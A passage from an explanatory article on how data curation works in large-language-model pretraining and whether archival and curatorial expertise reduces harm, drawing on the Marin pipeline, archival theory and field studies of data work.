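# Data curators in AI training: whether curation expertise reduces harm from models

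## What data curators do and where their decisions enter training

Data curation is the work of selecting, checking, describing and maintaining data so that it stays fit for use. Museums, archives and research libraries employ people to do it. AI developers use the term more narrowly, to mean deciding what a model will learn from. A large language model does most of its learning in a first stage, pretraining, on trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words). The choice of those tokens affects what the model knows and how it tends to behave.

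Some researchers argue that machine learning would produce fairer and more accountable models if it borrowed the methods of archivists and data curators. This claim about expertise is easily confused with the claim that filtering certain documents out of the training data makes a model safer. A filter can work well even if no expert wrote it, and experts may have to use one that works badly. Most experiments in this field test filters and provide little evidence about the people who design them.

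### Two meanings of curation

The term "data curation" comes from natural history museums, whose curators looked after physical specimens as scientific data. In *Foundations of Data Curation*, Palmer, Weber and colleagues (2013) trace what may be its first published use to a 1995 article by Diane Zorich on museum collections. They define it, for a training programme at the University of Illinois, as the active management of data for as long as it is of interest and use to scholars. *What is digital curation?*, from the Digital Curation Centre, a British body that advises research institutions, similarly emphasises maintaining and preserving research data and adding value to it.

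*The DCC Curation Lifecycle Model* (Higgins, 2008) sets out the DCC's standard account of the work, a lifecycle of eight sequential stages.

| Stage | What the curator does |
| --- | --- |
| Conceptualise | Plan the data, including how to capture and store it |
| Create or receive | Make the data, or accept it under a written collecting policy, and attach descriptive records |
| Appraise and select | Evaluate the data and choose what to keep, following documented policy and law |
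| Ingest | Transfer the data to an archive or repository |
| Preservation action | Clean and validate the data, and keep it authentic and usable |
| Store | Hold the data securely |
| Access, use and reuse | Make the data available, with access controls where necessary |
| Transform | Derive new data from the original, for example a subset or a new format |

Throughout all eight stages, curators describe the data, plan for its preservation, keep up with shared standards, and manage the whole process. When needed, they also dispose of data they did not select, reappraise data that fails validation, and migrate data to new formats.

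The curation stage most obviously relevant to AI is appraisal, which means deciding under a written policy what to keep and what to discard. *How to Appraise and Select Research Data for Curation* (Whyte and Wilson, 2010) treats it as a managed task. *Machine Learning Data Practices through a Data Curation Lens* (Bhardwaj, Gujral and colleagues, 2024) lists five reasons for doing it: to reduce the volume of data, make retrieval efficient, allow timely preservation, limit storage costs, and settle the legal position on storage and access. Preventing injury to third parties is not among them, although Bhardwaj and colleagues do say that curators weigh the risks of keeping data against the benefits. Appraisal is therefore a discipline for making accountable choices, which may or may not be safer.

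In machine learning, "curation" has taken on a narrower meaning. *DataComp-LM* (2024) provides a fixed pool of 240 trillion tokens from Common Crawl, a free archive of the web, on which researchers can test "data curation strategies" such as removing duplicates and filtering. Xu, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Data Strategies for Large Language Models*, prefer the term "data strategy", which they define as the selection, weighting and scheduling of training data. They call an example high quality if training on it improves the target objective from the model's current state, so the same page could be high quality for one training run and useless for another.

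Bhardwaj and colleagues use the term "false friends" for words that data curation and machine learning share but understand differently. Their main example is "reliability". Curators call data reliable when it can stand for the facts it attests to, while engineers call something reliable when it performs consistently. When the team rated published datasets against curatorial criteria, one rater gave a dataset full marks for long-term reliability because it had a permanent identifier and a maintenance plan, but the reference rating was "none". "Quality" looks like another false friend, and a more consequential one, because a developer who reports keeping only high-quality data may have made no judgement about harm.

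### Who does the work

A data curator judges what data is and whether to keep it, while a data manager handles its storage, access and records. One person often does both jobs.

The term "data steward" is less settled. Palmer and colleagues use "stewardship" to mean the steady upkeep of a shared resource, which they consider less active than curation. Verhulst (2025), in *Data Stewardship Decoded*, uses "steward" in nearly the opposite sense, for people who proactively arrange access to data across organisations for public benefit. He assigns storage and security to a "data custodian", legal and ethical standards to a compliance officer, and internal strategy mostly to a chief data officer. But he also gives stewards a role in validating datasets for AI, so job titles don't reliably identify who chose a model's training data.

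The people who curate training data at AI developers are usually engineers or machine-learning researchers. Marin, an open project at the organisation Open Athena, is unusual in naming them. In August 2026, its team of ten began training a model with 535 billion parameters on 18 trillion tokens. Hall (2026), in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*, credits Will Held with finding most of the source data, running the experiments that fixed the final mixture, and building the evaluations. Mark Muchane, who had joined only weeks before the launch, built and audited parts of the system that scores documents for quality. A handful of people made choices that covered billions of documents. In his account of the pipeline, Held uses the older term "curator", writing that "a good curator begins by writing down what there is to work with."

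Annotators label individual examples, for instance as toxic or educational, and developers use the labels to train classifiers that score the rest of the data. Xu and colleagues note that each new property needs its own annotations, and that a language model now usually provides them. In those cases, people exercise their judgement by writing the definition that the language model applies, rather than by labelling each example.

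### A pretraining pipeline, step by step

The Marin team uses software called Datakit to turn open datasets into a training mixture. Held (2026) reports in *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* that, for the project's most recent large run, Datakit started with 152 datasets containing 18.71 billion documents and 25.25 trillion tokens.

The work starts with choosing sources. Most of Marin's tokens come from a few very large collections by the research institute AI2, NVIDIA, Hugging Face and a European Union language project, which drew on public archives of the web and of software. The rest come from many small sources, such as digitised books and mathematics problems. The team's rule is to admit a dataset only if its creator has licensed it permissively or has explicitly allowed model training. This is a human decision with an ethical element, and it resembles an archive's collecting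 policy. The team also inherits decisions made by upstream organisations, because whatever they dropped from their crawls never reached Datakit, and nobody at Marin could decide whether to keep it.

Text extraction comes next in a pipeline that starts from raw web pages. (Marin mostly inherits this step too, because it builds on finished datasets.) A program separates each page's text from its menus and styling, and people choose which program to use. *Current language model training leaves large parts of the internet on the table*, an article in The Decoder, describes a study by researchers at Apple, Stanford and the University of Washington, who ran three common extractors over the same web data and then applied identical filters. Only 39% of the pages that survived filtering came through more than one extractor. Pooling the output of all three raised the token count by up to 71%, or 58%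 after more duplicates were removed, while benchmark scores stayed the same. One of the extractors, JusText, often dropped tables and code. A developer who looked only at average scores would have little reason to notice that the choice of extractor had excluded much of the web.

Developers then remove duplicates. According to Held's summary, Datakit removed 2.13 trillion tokens and 2.33 billion documents at this step, or 8.4% of the tokens and 12.5% of the documents. The removed documents were shorter than average, at about 910 tokens each against 1,350 for the whole collection. Held also writes in a figure caption that Datakit "removes most tokens during deduplication". Read literally, that would mean more than 12.6 trillion tokens. The caption makes sense only if it refers to the tokens that Datakit discards, nearly all of which it removes during deduplication.

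When deduplicating, curators decide what counts as a duplicate and how widely to search for one. They can match documents exactly or approximately, and within each source or, as Marin does, across all of them. In a forum post titled *Simple exact deduplication removes 2/3 of data*, Hugging Face user egor-pakhomov reported that exact matching cut FineWeb, a popular web dataset, from 15 trillion tokens to 5 trillion. The post is unverified and should carry little weight. Deduplication also bears on harm. If a thousand sites have copied the same abusive or private text, removing 999 copies reduces the model's exposure to it, even if no one has judged the text harmful.

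Filtering is the step that people usually have in mind when they talk about curation and safety. A quality filter keeps documents that the developer expects to improve the model's performance. A safety filter removes documents that the developer expects to make it harmful. Both can be simple rules. Xu and colleagues collect examples from well-known datasets:

- keep documents of 50 to 100,000 words, with a mean word length between 3 and 10 characters
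- drop documents in which more than 30% of the lines are duplicates
- drop anything from a web address on a blocklist
- drop anything that contains a word from a list of bad words

Someone picked each of those numbers and compiled each of those lists. The choices can be blunt. One rule in C4, an early web dataset, checked whether lines ended in punctuation and removed about 30% of tokens. FineWeb, a later dataset, uses milder rules instead.

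The alternative to a rule is a classifier, a small model that scores each document for a property such as educational value or toxicity. Classifiers detect more than rules do, but they also respond to surface features such as style. Xu and colleagues cite a test in which researchers rephrased documents in the style of Wikipedia, and one widely used classifier of educational value reversed its classification of about 7% of them. People decide which property to score, what examples to train the classifier on, where to set the threshold, and what to do with a document that falls below it. Datakit's quality scorer sorts documents into five bands, with different thresholds for code, prose and mathematics. A document's band helps determine how often it appears in training. Held reasons that relatively low-quality text is still useful because much of the input a model receives in the world will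 be messy.

Developers also remove test answers from training data, a step called decontamination. A model trained on a benchmark's answers will score well on it whatever its abilities, and Held warns that a portion of a dataset labelled for training may contain a benchmark's test questions. Datakit discards any document that shares an exact run of 13 words with a benchmark. This removed 13.66 billion tokens, about 0.05% of the total, but the rule will miss paraphrases. People decide which benchmarks to protect and how long a match must be.

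Curators next choose the mixture, meaning how often each kind of document appears in training. Datakit assigns every document to one of 40 topics and one of five quality bands, which makes 200 buckets. The Marin team then trained just over 1,000 small models, each on a different mixture of the buckets, and tested them on benchmarks. (Held's figure plots 872 of these runs.) A regression fitted to the results estimates how a mixture will score, and the team used it to guide the final mixture.

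Mixing weights apply to whole buckets, which limits what a curator can do at this point. If bucket *k* receives a share α<sub>k</sub> of the sampling and holds n<sub>k</sub> documents, each document in it has a probability of α<sub>k</sub>/n<sub>k</sub> of being drawn next. Suppressing one vile document in an otherwise good bucket therefore requires a filter. More importantly, the procedure optimises whatever the benchmarks measure. If none of them measures harm, the regression will not take it into account, so the choice of benchmarks may be the most important human judgement in this step.

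Some mixtures come from a less orderly process. The *Marin 8B Retrospective* reports that Marin's team did not plan the data phases in advance for an earlier model with 8 billion parameters. The team changed the mixture when they found they had more time, and again when time ran short and new datasets had appeared.

Curators keep records at every stage of the pipeline. Marin's catalogue lists each source's provenance (where it came from and what has happened to it), its licence and, where possible, its exact version. The team chose not to republish other people's data, so if a creator withdraws a dataset, it disappears from Marin's pipeline too. Held accepts that this prevents anyone from reproducing the training set exactly. Honouring opt-out requests also conflicts with the curatorial value of integrity. Bhardwaj and colleagues give the archival meaning of integrity as "complete and unaltered",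 and a dataset that honours these requests cannot stay complete.

Curators' decisions also enter during post-training, when developers use smaller collections of instructions, preferences and feedback to shape how the model behaves. Xu and colleagues observe that smaller pools and richer feedback often make it practical to choose individual examples at this stage. A human expert could read a meaningful share of such a collection, which nobody could do with 18.71 billion documents.

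### What a filter's error rates mean

Precision and recall measure how well a safety filter works. Precision is the share of flagged documents that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful documents that the filter flags. A filter can have high recall but low precision because harmful documents are usually rare.

Take 1,000,000 documents, of which 1,000 are harmful. The filter catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

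- Harmful documents flagged: 0.90 × 1,000 = 900
- Harmless documents flagged: 0.01 × 999,000 = 9,990
- Total flagged: 10,890
- Precision: 900 / 10,890, or about 8%
- Harmful documents that remain: 100

Eleven in every twelve flagged documents are harmless. Still, the filter has cut the harmful share of the data from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 10,000 while removing 1% of the good documents. Whether that is a good trade depends on which 9,990 harmless documents it removed. Losing a random 1% would hardly matter, but the filter has done damage of its own if those documents are mostly medical advice or mostly writing by one minority.

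Precision also depends on how common the harmful material is. If 100,000 of the million documents were harmful, the same error rates would give a precision of about 91%. So a filter tested on a sample rich in harmful text will show much higher precision than it achieves on the open web.

A person can feasibly review everything the filter flags when the collection is small: 10,890 documents at one minute each would take about 180 hours. On a collection the size of Marin's, the same rates would produce about 204 million flagged documents and miss 1.9 million harmful ones. At that scale, experts have to apply their judgement to the definition of "harmful", the labelled examples and the threshold. Recall can't be measured until someone has settled the definition.

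### The harms at issue, and what a claim for expertise has to show

Four kinds of harm come up repeatedly in arguments about training data, and they call for different decisions.

One kind of harm is the degrading portrayal or exclusion of groups of people. Bhardwaj and colleagues cite image-captioning systems that made gendered predictions from context, and hate-speech detectors that wrongly classified members of racial minorities as hateful. Removing documents can make this harm worse if those were the documents in which the group appeared. A second kind is abusive or private content, such as slurs or someone's personal details, which the model may repeat because it was in the training data. A third is dangerous knowledge, which covers what a model can state or do, such as help with a weapon. The case for deletion is most direct for this kind. A fourth is harmful behaviour, which concerns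 how a model tends to act and may not trace back to any document that a reader would pick out as harmful.

In each case what finally counts is downstream harm, meaning injury to people caused by a model in use. A bad score on a test is at most a sign of it. For expert curation to reduce downstream harm, four things must be true:

1. Expertise changes decisions. Given the same data and budget, a trained curator chooses differently from an engineer, a crowd worker or a language model.
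2. Those decisions change the dataset. They survive upstream filtering, automated rules and mixture weights, and alter what the model reads.
3. The changed dataset changes the model, in what it knows or how it tends to behave.
4. The changed model does less harm to people once it is in use.

The evidence is stronger for some of these links than for others. There is little doubt that datasets change models in general. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of public datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2025. Better data improved compute efficiency 12.0-fold, and better model designs improved it 3.7-fold. The experiment was small, it measured ability on fairly easy tests, and the newer datasets reflected wider collection as well as better filtering. The results also don't show whether better data reduces harm, since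 a dataset that makes a model more capable may make it more dangerous.

Experiments that compare a model trained on filtered data with one trained on unfiltered data address the third link, and sometimes part of the fourth. They rarely address the first because they seldom compare an expert's filter with anyone else's. Studies of curators at work can show skilled judgement, but they don't trace its effect on a trained model.

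In the worked example, a real improvement in filtering could fail to make the model safer. Suppose an expert rewrites the definition of "harmful" and recall rises from 90% to 95%, leaving 50 harmful documents instead of 100. If the model can learn the same dangerous fact from 50 documents as from 100, the better filter doesn't prevent it from learning that fact. Suppose the expert instead halves the 9,990 wrongly flagged documents. If those were mostly by or about one group of people, the benefit could be considerable, but a test of dangerous knowledge would not detect it.

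## The argument for archival methods, and the objection from scale

Jo and Gebru (2020), in *Lessons from Archives*, proposed a specialism within machine learning for collecting and annotating sociocultural data, with methods learned from archivists. Sociocultural data here means the text and images in which people record their own and each other's lives. Their argument is an analogy between the two fields, and they trained no models, so it depends on whether each step of the reasoning holds.

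### From biased data to archival procedure

The argument starts from the claim that data can bias a model even if the collector makes no mistakes. Some data accurately records an unequal world. If a country has had no women presidents, its political news will show none. Other data is missing. Few photographs of women's faces are available from the United Arab Emirates because women there face a stigma against being photographed, and Gestapo officers burned their records at the end of the Second World War. Data scraped from the web has both problems, and reweighting can't restore missing documents. Jo and Gebru conclude that people have to intervene during collection, before they sample or reweight anything.

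They then claim that machine learning researchers rarely intervene in data collection. They place collection methods on a scale from "laissez-faire" (taking whatever is available) to "interventionist", with web crawls at one end and selective archives at the other. Their evidence is fairly thin. Among the titles of papers accepted at a 2019 computational linguistics conference, they found at least seven about Twitter, five about other social media text and nine about online news. Practice has also changed since then, and pipelines such as Marin's Datakit now discard and reweight a great deal of data. But these pipelines mostly remove material from what crawlers happened to find, whereas archivists also look for what is missing.

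Desai, Pasquetto and colleagues (2024), in *An archival perspective on pretraining data*, offer a version of the claim that fits current practice better. They describe pretraining datasets as informal archives, and filtering as a kind of appraisal. Their comparison of four well-known datasets shows how much appraisals of private information differ. OpenAI published nothing about how it handled such information in WebText, the dataset behind its early language model GPT-2. The Pile's creators emphasised that all their data was already public. The ROOTS team removed email addresses, social media handles and IP addresses. The Dolma team removed phone numbers, email addresses and IP addresses, and invited people to request further removals. Most dataset creators say little about why they handle private information as they do. Developers therefore do intervene, but seldom under a policy that an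 outsider could check.

Archives, by contrast, have established procedures, which Jo and Gebru group under consent, inclusivity, power, transparency, and ethics and privacy. On consent, they point to community archives, where the people described in the records own the collection. Mukurtu, a content management system for indigenous communities, lets members upload material, mark what is sensitive and decide who may see it. Crowdsourced labelling in machine learning usually offers a fixed list of labels, and such lists go out of date. The US census, for example, listed three racial categories in 1860 and eight in 1890. On inclusivity, an archive publishes a mission statement naming the subjects or groups it has committed to document, so outsiders can see where the collection falls short.

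Power here means the unequal ability of large and small institutions to collect data, and libraries respond by forming consortia that share the cost. For transparency, archivists record how they reached their decisions as well as what the collection contains. Professional codes cover ethics and privacy, and an archivist who breaches one can lose membership of a professional association. These codes are the part of the analogy most relevant to expertise. Jo and Gebru argue that a full-time data collector with a professional code can resist an employer who wants to cut corners. An engineer who handles data as a side task has less professional backing for refusing.

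Hutchinson, Smart and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Accountability for Machine Learning Datasets*, explain that no such profession has emerged because conferences reward new algorithms, textbooks give data little space, and the field does not recognise data as a specialism. The low standing of data work leads to poor documentation, which lowers its standing further. They draw their remedy from software engineering rather than archives. They want every dataset to have five documents, each with a named owner: a requirements specification, a design document, a diary of how the team built it, a testing report and a maintenance plan. They also want teams to treat a dataset as "guilty until proven innocent", and to have an adversarial tester look for harms that its creators didn't foresee. They consider such practices necessary but not sufficient for accountability.

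In a 2021 paper that Bhardwaj and colleagues summarise, Bender and co-authors warn that developers build up "documentation debt" when they train language models on large amounts of data that nobody has curated or described. They recommend that developers set aside time for curation and documentation, and talk to stakeholders early in the design.

Leavy, Siapera and O'Sullivan (2021), in *Ethical data curation for AI*, focus more on what a curator should notice. Drawing on feminist epistemology and critical theories of race, they propose four principles. Curators should ask whose perspectives and labour a dataset reflects, interpret data in the context that produced it, keep revising their own judgements, and question which kinds of knowledge they treat as legitimate. The principles help a curator decide what to examine, but they are less help when two of them conflict, for example when including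 a marginalised group's writing would expose the people who wrote it.

None of these authors tests whether better procedure makes models less harmful, and Jo and Gebru's own case study shows why that can't be assumed. WebText holds 8 million documents that Reddit users had linked to in posts with at least three net upvotes. A 2013 survey had found that American Reddit users were more likely to be young, male and urban. Jo and Gebru draft a mission statement for WebText that describes its origin and limits, and another for a companion dataset of American English from people who seldom write online, which staff could gather from community archives and recorded interviews. The first statement would tell users more about WebText but leave its documents unchanged. Carrying out the second would change a model's training data, mostly by adding to it. That might well reduce the exclusion of certain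 groups, but it would do little about dangerous knowledge, which isn't among the five headings. Jo and Gebru also suggest that a committee with outside experts should rule on private and extremist material, but they don't specify its criteria.

### An appraisal policy for a web forum

A written appraisal policy would have to supply those criteria. Suppose a developer is considering a health forum with 12 boards and 3 million posts as training data. On most boards, patients advise each other about drugs and daily life, but on one they mainly insult each other, and some of the abuse spreads to the other boards.

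Jo and Gebru interviewed archivists at the Hoover Archives, a collection on twentieth-century wars and revolutions. The archivists described a four-level appraisal process in which committees handle the first two levels and professional curators and processors handle the other two. The right-hand column below gives invented examples of what a developer might write at each level.

| Level | What the archive does | What the developer might write for the forum |
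| --- | --- | --- |
| Mission statement | Names the subjects it is committed to | "We want the model to understand how patients describe illness and treatment in their own words." |
| Collection policy | States what to collect, what to leave out and where to look | "Take public boards only. Find a second source for older patients, who rarely post here." |
| Appraisal | Judges whether a source fits the mission, and weighs its rarity, authenticity and future value | "Read the moderation rules and 500 posts from each board. Admit or refuse each board, and record why." |
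| Processing | Works through admitted material by folder or document, and discards items that are private or irrelevant | "Remove names and contact details. Drop threads that exist to attack someone. Keep threads in which people report abuse." |

The policy needs a few more clauses. Under *ETHICS Framework from Archives to Data*, a 2026 guide by Rogers, Rae and Santana Arroyo for librarians and archivists who turn historical records into datasets, the developer would identify the people affected, collect no more than the purpose requires, and plan for takedown requests. Takedown doesn't always end a dataset's use. The Pile came off the web after a copyright notice, but according to Desai and colleagues, researchers still use it widely. Bhardwaj and colleagues note that curators schedule reappraisal when they take data in. The developer might schedule the forum data's reappraisal for after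 a change of moderators or a change in medical guidance.

The policy matters most where it disagrees with a simple blocklist. It would keep a patient's useful account of coming off a painkiller, which a blocklist would delete for its swearing. It would also remove another member's polite explanation of why a named woman deserves her illness, which a blocklist would miss. A third post recommends a dangerous dose, and the reply below corrects it. If the pipeline splits the thread into separate posts, the model may learn the dose without the correction. Archivists traditionally keep material in its original order, a principle Desai and colleagues call *respect des fonds*, and doing the same here would keep the two posts together. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes pretraining curation as turning raw data from many sources into a single collection of clean, plain-text documents,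 a process that can easily lose this kind of context.

Even with a policy, the hardest decisions would remain. Patients sometimes know things about living with a disease that their doctors don't, but they are also sometimes wrong in ways that could kill someone. The principles of Leavy and colleagues would push a curator to take the patients seriously, while a clinician on the committee might want to exclude half the message board. The policy would make this disagreement visible and provide a record of who settled it, which is useful even if the decision turns out to be poor.

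An engineer could also fill in the table. The argument for expertise is that an archivist, a nurse or a long-standing member of the forum would fill it in better, which can only be checked by testing human judgement. The example shows only that curation involves decisions that expertise could affect.

### At one minute a document

The obvious objection is that modern training sets are too large for anyone to read. Datakit started with 18.71 billion documents. Reading each one for a minute would take about 312 million hours, or about 183,000 working years of 1,700 hours. Jo and Gebru concede that machine-learning datasets tend to be larger than archives and that full-time staff and documentation are expensive. They suggest sharing the cost through consortia. If a hundred organisations split the reading equally, each would still need more than 1,800 working years.

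The objection from scale has grown stronger since they wrote. At the same pace, one person would need about 78 working years to read WebText, their example, so a large company could have hired enough people to read it in a year. Marin's collection has over 2,300 times as many documents.

The simplest form of the objection misdescribes archives, though, because archivists don't promise to read every page. As Desai and colleagues point out, archivists developed appraisal as their collections grew. They often judge a body of records as a whole, and at Hoover only the last of the four levels involves going through individual items. Curators of training data could likewise judge sources, write criteria, check samples and label the examples that train a filter. Datakit drew on 152 datasets, and a curator who spent a 40-hour week on each would finish in under four working years. Desai and colleagues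 suggest that affected communities could help define toxicity or quality, and that researchers could then build automated measures from those definitions.

This reply preserves much of the archival case but little of the fourth level, where archivists catch the individual item that shouldn't be there, because sampling measures common harms well but can easily miss rare ones. Reading the whole imaginary forum would take about 29 working years, while reading 500 posts from each board would take 100 hours. If 60 of the 500 posts from one board are abusive, the curator can be fairly confident that the true share is between 9% and 15%, which is enough to decide whether to admit the board. But if none of the 500 contains a home address, up to about 0.6% of the board's posts could still contain one, or 1,500 posts on a board of 250,000.

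A filter can search for the rare items, but the curator then judges the data only indirectly. A classifier also produces a score where an archivist would have recorded a reason, so someone whose writing it removed has little basis for an appeal. Scale weakens consent most, because a curator can negotiate with the owner of a forum but hardly with each of its members.

Another reply is that developers could collect less. *Documentation & accountability*, from DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, calls for curation that gathers only the data a specific model needs. Ten full-time curators could read about a million documents a year. At the average length in Marin's collection, that comes to 1.4 billion tokens, less than one ten-thousandth of the 18 trillion in Marin's latest training run. That could be plenty for a narrow model or for post-training. Training a general-purpose model on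 so little would mean giving up much of the capability developers want, and few are likely to do so voluntarily. Desai and colleagues suggest investigating a possible middle course, in which developers build modular models from smaller datasets that communities could curate.

### Archives have excluded people too

Archivists are supposed to teach dataset developers how to represent a wide range of people, but their own record on this is poor. Traditional archives concentrated on the papers of governments and elites, and began to document other people's lives in earnest only with the rise of social history in the 1960s. Jo and Gebru acknowledge this history, and accept that selective collecting concentrates power in the people who select and that political pressure can determine what is collected. They answer that several layers of review by several people spread that power more widely than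 having a single engineer compile a dataset.

That is probably true as a comparison. But a committee can apply a mission statement faithfully and still exclude people if the statement itself excludes them. Desai and colleagues have a better answer, which is that archivists came to examine their own power because historians looked for marginalised groups in the archives and found gaps, which the field calls "silences". On this view, developers should learn from the archivists' failure as well as from how they repaired it. But the repair took decades and has its own drawbacks. Critics of community archives complain that quality falls as more people contribute, and Desai and colleagues warn that careless participation schemes add to the burden on communities that are already marginalised.

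The difference in purpose may be the more serious problem. Archives preserve records for future readers, while developers want a model that performs well and often have commercial reasons to keep their data secret. Jo and Gebru reply that authenticity, privacy and inclusivity should matter in machine learning too, which is fair but doesn't remove the conflict. An archivist may keep a hateful pamphlet because it is evidence of hatred. Archivists who hold offensive colonial records consult the people affected, mark the offensive passages and add notes on their context. A reader sees those notes beside the document, but a model trained on both may not connect them.

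Rarity is a clearer case of conflict. The Hoover archivists consider it when they judge a source's value, and a rare source is usually worth more to an archive. When a source contains dangerous knowledge, rarity should often count against keeping it. If a method for making a pathogen more lethal appears in only three documents, removing them might keep it from the model, whereas removing three copies of something found on a thousand websites would not. An archivist who applied the usual criteria would be inclined to save the three rare documents. Archival training therefore looks most useful for harms of portrayal, exclusion and privacy, and curators may have to unlearn part of it when the harm comes from dangerous knowledge.

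### Proposals from libraries and archives, and their uptake

Libraries and archives have mostly written guidance for their own projects. *The "Collections as ML Data" Checklist for Machine Learning & Cultural Heritage* (Lee, 2022) is for people who apply machine learning to digital collections, who can publish their completed checklist alongside their results. Lee assembled the questions from existing checklists and library reports, revised them against five projects, and then asked colleagues for comments. The questions address risks such as exploiting the people who appear in a collection and using machine learning where a project doesn't need it. The five case studies suggest that practitioners can use the checklist, but they can't show that it prevents harm, because Lee did not compare projects that used it with projects that didn't.

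The 2026 framework from Rogers and colleagues starts a step earlier, with whether to make a dataset at all, and treats legal permission as a minimum. Users grade their project on each point using a four-level scale, from fully addressed to not addressed. But Rogers and colleagues decline to add up the grades or offer the framework as a compliance checklist, so a regulator could not easily use it to certify a training set. In *Preserving the Past, Generating the Future*, Rodriguez and Thierstein propose adapting archival provenance to generative AI so that developers can credit original authors and keep related pieces of data linked. They concede that large models make ownership difficult to trace.

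AI developers have taken up little of this. Cushing, Little and Osti (2026), in *Reciprocal Collaboration*, report that the humanities and social science scholars who make such proposals acknowledge this. When the fields work together, a humanities scholar often "parachutes in" to advise on one issue, such as ethics, and has no say in the project's direction. Cushing and colleagues want both sides to shape the questions from the start. They look for lessons in the history of libraries, archives and museums that merged or pooled their work. That history is only partly encouraging, because staff tended to retreat into their own disciplines when managers used a merger to cut jobs.

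They mention one possible exception at second hand. A 2025 white paper from the Alan Turing Institute hints that the Chinese developer DeepSeek has deliberately hired humanities scholars, who play an important part in evaluating its data. Cushing and colleagues found little research on how to put humanities concepts into practice in AI. In one study they cite, students of machine learning and human-computer interaction took part in design workshops. The students were open to the ideas but had trouble reconciling them with the results-driven habits of their field.

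## How data work is done: interviews, observation and reviews of documentation

*Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues, 2021) is based on interviews with 53 AI practitioners about where their data came from and what happened when something was wrong with it. The team, from Google Research, held the interviews remotely between May and July 2020, for about 75 minutes each. Twenty-three of the practitioners worked in India or on projects there, 16 in the United States and 14 in East and West Africa. They were building AI for uses where errors can do serious damage, such as cancer diagnosis, lending and landslide detection.

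Sambasivan and colleagues define a "data cascade" as a series of compounding events in which a data problem causes further problems downstream. Of the practitioners, 92% had experienced at least one cascade, and 45.3% reported two or more in a given project. The team traced the cascades to four root causes, and some practitioners reported more than one cause.

| Root cause | Share of practitioners | Example from the interviews |
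| --- | --- | --- |
| The physical world differs from the training data, or changes | 54.7% | Weather shifts a roadside camera, and the model stops detecting traffic violations |
| Developers know too little about the field they are working in | 43.4% | A model learns from past insurance decisions, of which 10–15% were wrong by one developer's estimate |
| Developers and their partners have conflicting rewards | 32.1% | Field staff forget to reset a GPS app, which records their position every hour instead of every five minutes |
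| Organisations don't document data for each other | 20.8% | A robotics team loses four months of medical data after collaborators change its structure |

The 92% figure includes cascades that only wasted a team's time as well as those that hurt the people the model was meant to help, and Sambasivan and colleagues give no separate figure for harm. They recruited partly through professional networks and personal contacts, so the sample may not be typical. They had hoped to observe people at work, but the pandemic prevented it. The study therefore relies on practitioners' own accounts of what went wrong and why. Those accounts may be mistaken, for example when a developer blames bad data for a failure caused by the model.

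The most common cause of failure was training a model on cleaner data than it received in use. Some teams trained models to detect eye disease on spotless images, and the models failed in clinics when the images had small specks of dust. One practitioner in Indian healthcare said that a lower-quality dataset often produced a more robust model. A quality filter that discarded every blurred image would have made these models worse. A curator who had seen the clinic's cameras in use might have kept some of the blurred images.

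### A data cascade from first error to harm

One of the cascades began with records of poaching in India. A developer built a model to predict where poachers would strike, but most past attacks were missing from the data. The team didn't know this when they deployed the model.

Standard testing would probably not have revealed the gap. Developers usually hold back part of their data, train on the rest, and check the model's predictions against the part they held back. Suppose a reserve suffers 100 attacks a year, but its records include only 30, all of them near the main road. The developers train on 24 of these and test on the other six, and the model correctly predicts five. Its recall in the test is 83%. If it does equally well on all the attacks near the road and misses all the others, it will predict 25 of the 100 attacks, so its true recall is 25%. The test can't detect the problem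 because the test records have the same gap as the training records. (These numbers are invented, but Sambasivan and colleagues use poaching to make the same point. They distinguish how well a model fits its data from how well the data represents the world, and argue that developers measure only the first.)

After deployment, patrollers told the team that the predicted locations were wrong, and the team learned from them how much was missing. The patrollers were already short of resources, and following the predictions might have led them to spend too much time in some areas and leave others open to poachers. The developer described this as a risk, and Sambasivan and colleagues don't report that it happened. The last step from bad data to harm is therefore plausible but unmeasured, even in one of their clearest cases.

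The patrollers who found the error knew the reserve but had no training in data curation. A curator's training might have helped in a different way, by prompting someone to ask who had made the records and what they would have left out. Several developers in the study worked with experts in the relevant field, but mostly to collect data or find out why a model was failing. Some cascades took two or three years to appear, and by then collecting the data again could be expensive or impossible.

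It is uncertain how much of this applies to large language models. Only five of the 53 practitioners worked mainly on language, and problems with camera maintenance don't arise when scraping websites. Missing documentation and ignorance of the subject matter seem more likely to affect language models too. A developer may not know which patients write on a health forum, just as a developer may not know which attacks the patrollers recorded.

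### Curators at a social science archive

Few of the people Sambasivan and colleagues interviewed would have called themselves curators. In *The craft and coordination of data curation*, Thomer, Akmon and colleagues (2022) studied full-time curators at ICPSR, a University of Michigan archive that holds more than 16,000 social science studies. They interviewed 37 ICPSR staff in 2019 and 2020, including ten curators and seven curation supervisors. They also analysed the logs in which curators recorded their hours between February 2017 and December 2019. They did not watch anyone work, but these logs are the closest that any study in this group comes to observation.

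The logs cover about 48,000 hours. Quality checks took 27% of the time, and transforming data, for example by marking missing values or merging files, took 26%. Planning took 12%, while writing metadata (the records that let people search for a dataset) and other documentation took about 6% each. These shares are approximate because the team trained a classifier to sort the log entries by type of work, and it was only 75% accurate. One curator also admitted forgetting the log until a job was nearly finished.

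ICPSR has written standards and three levels of curation, from basic to intensive, but its curators described their work as a craft. They first form a picture of the whole dataset and its possible users, then do the tasks in whatever order suits them. One curator fills in the required plan but also scrolls through tables of how often each answer occurs, and has many times found problems there that would otherwise have gone unnoticed. The same curator complained that some standards were merely "somebody's preference". Another said that two curators might reasonably prepare the same data differently because they imagined different users.

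This variation complicates any claim that expert curation makes models safer, because two experts may make different decisions. To deal with this problem, ICPSR has a second curator check the work, and curators take difficult cases to a supervisor. An AI developer who hired a single archivist would get one person's judgement without these checks.

One of the curators' duties is to protect research participants from the harm of being identified. Before releasing a dataset, they assess whether someone could use it to identify participants, and they alter or remove details that make this too easy. One curator was happy to settle questions about labels without help but would consult a supervisor about a difficult disclosure risk. Developers could apply similar skills to personal details in training data. But Thomer and colleagues didn't measure whether this work prevented any identifications,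 or compare the curators' decisions with those that engineers would have made. They also interviewed only curators with at least a year's experience, so they can't show what a novice would have missed.

### People who create machine-learning datasets

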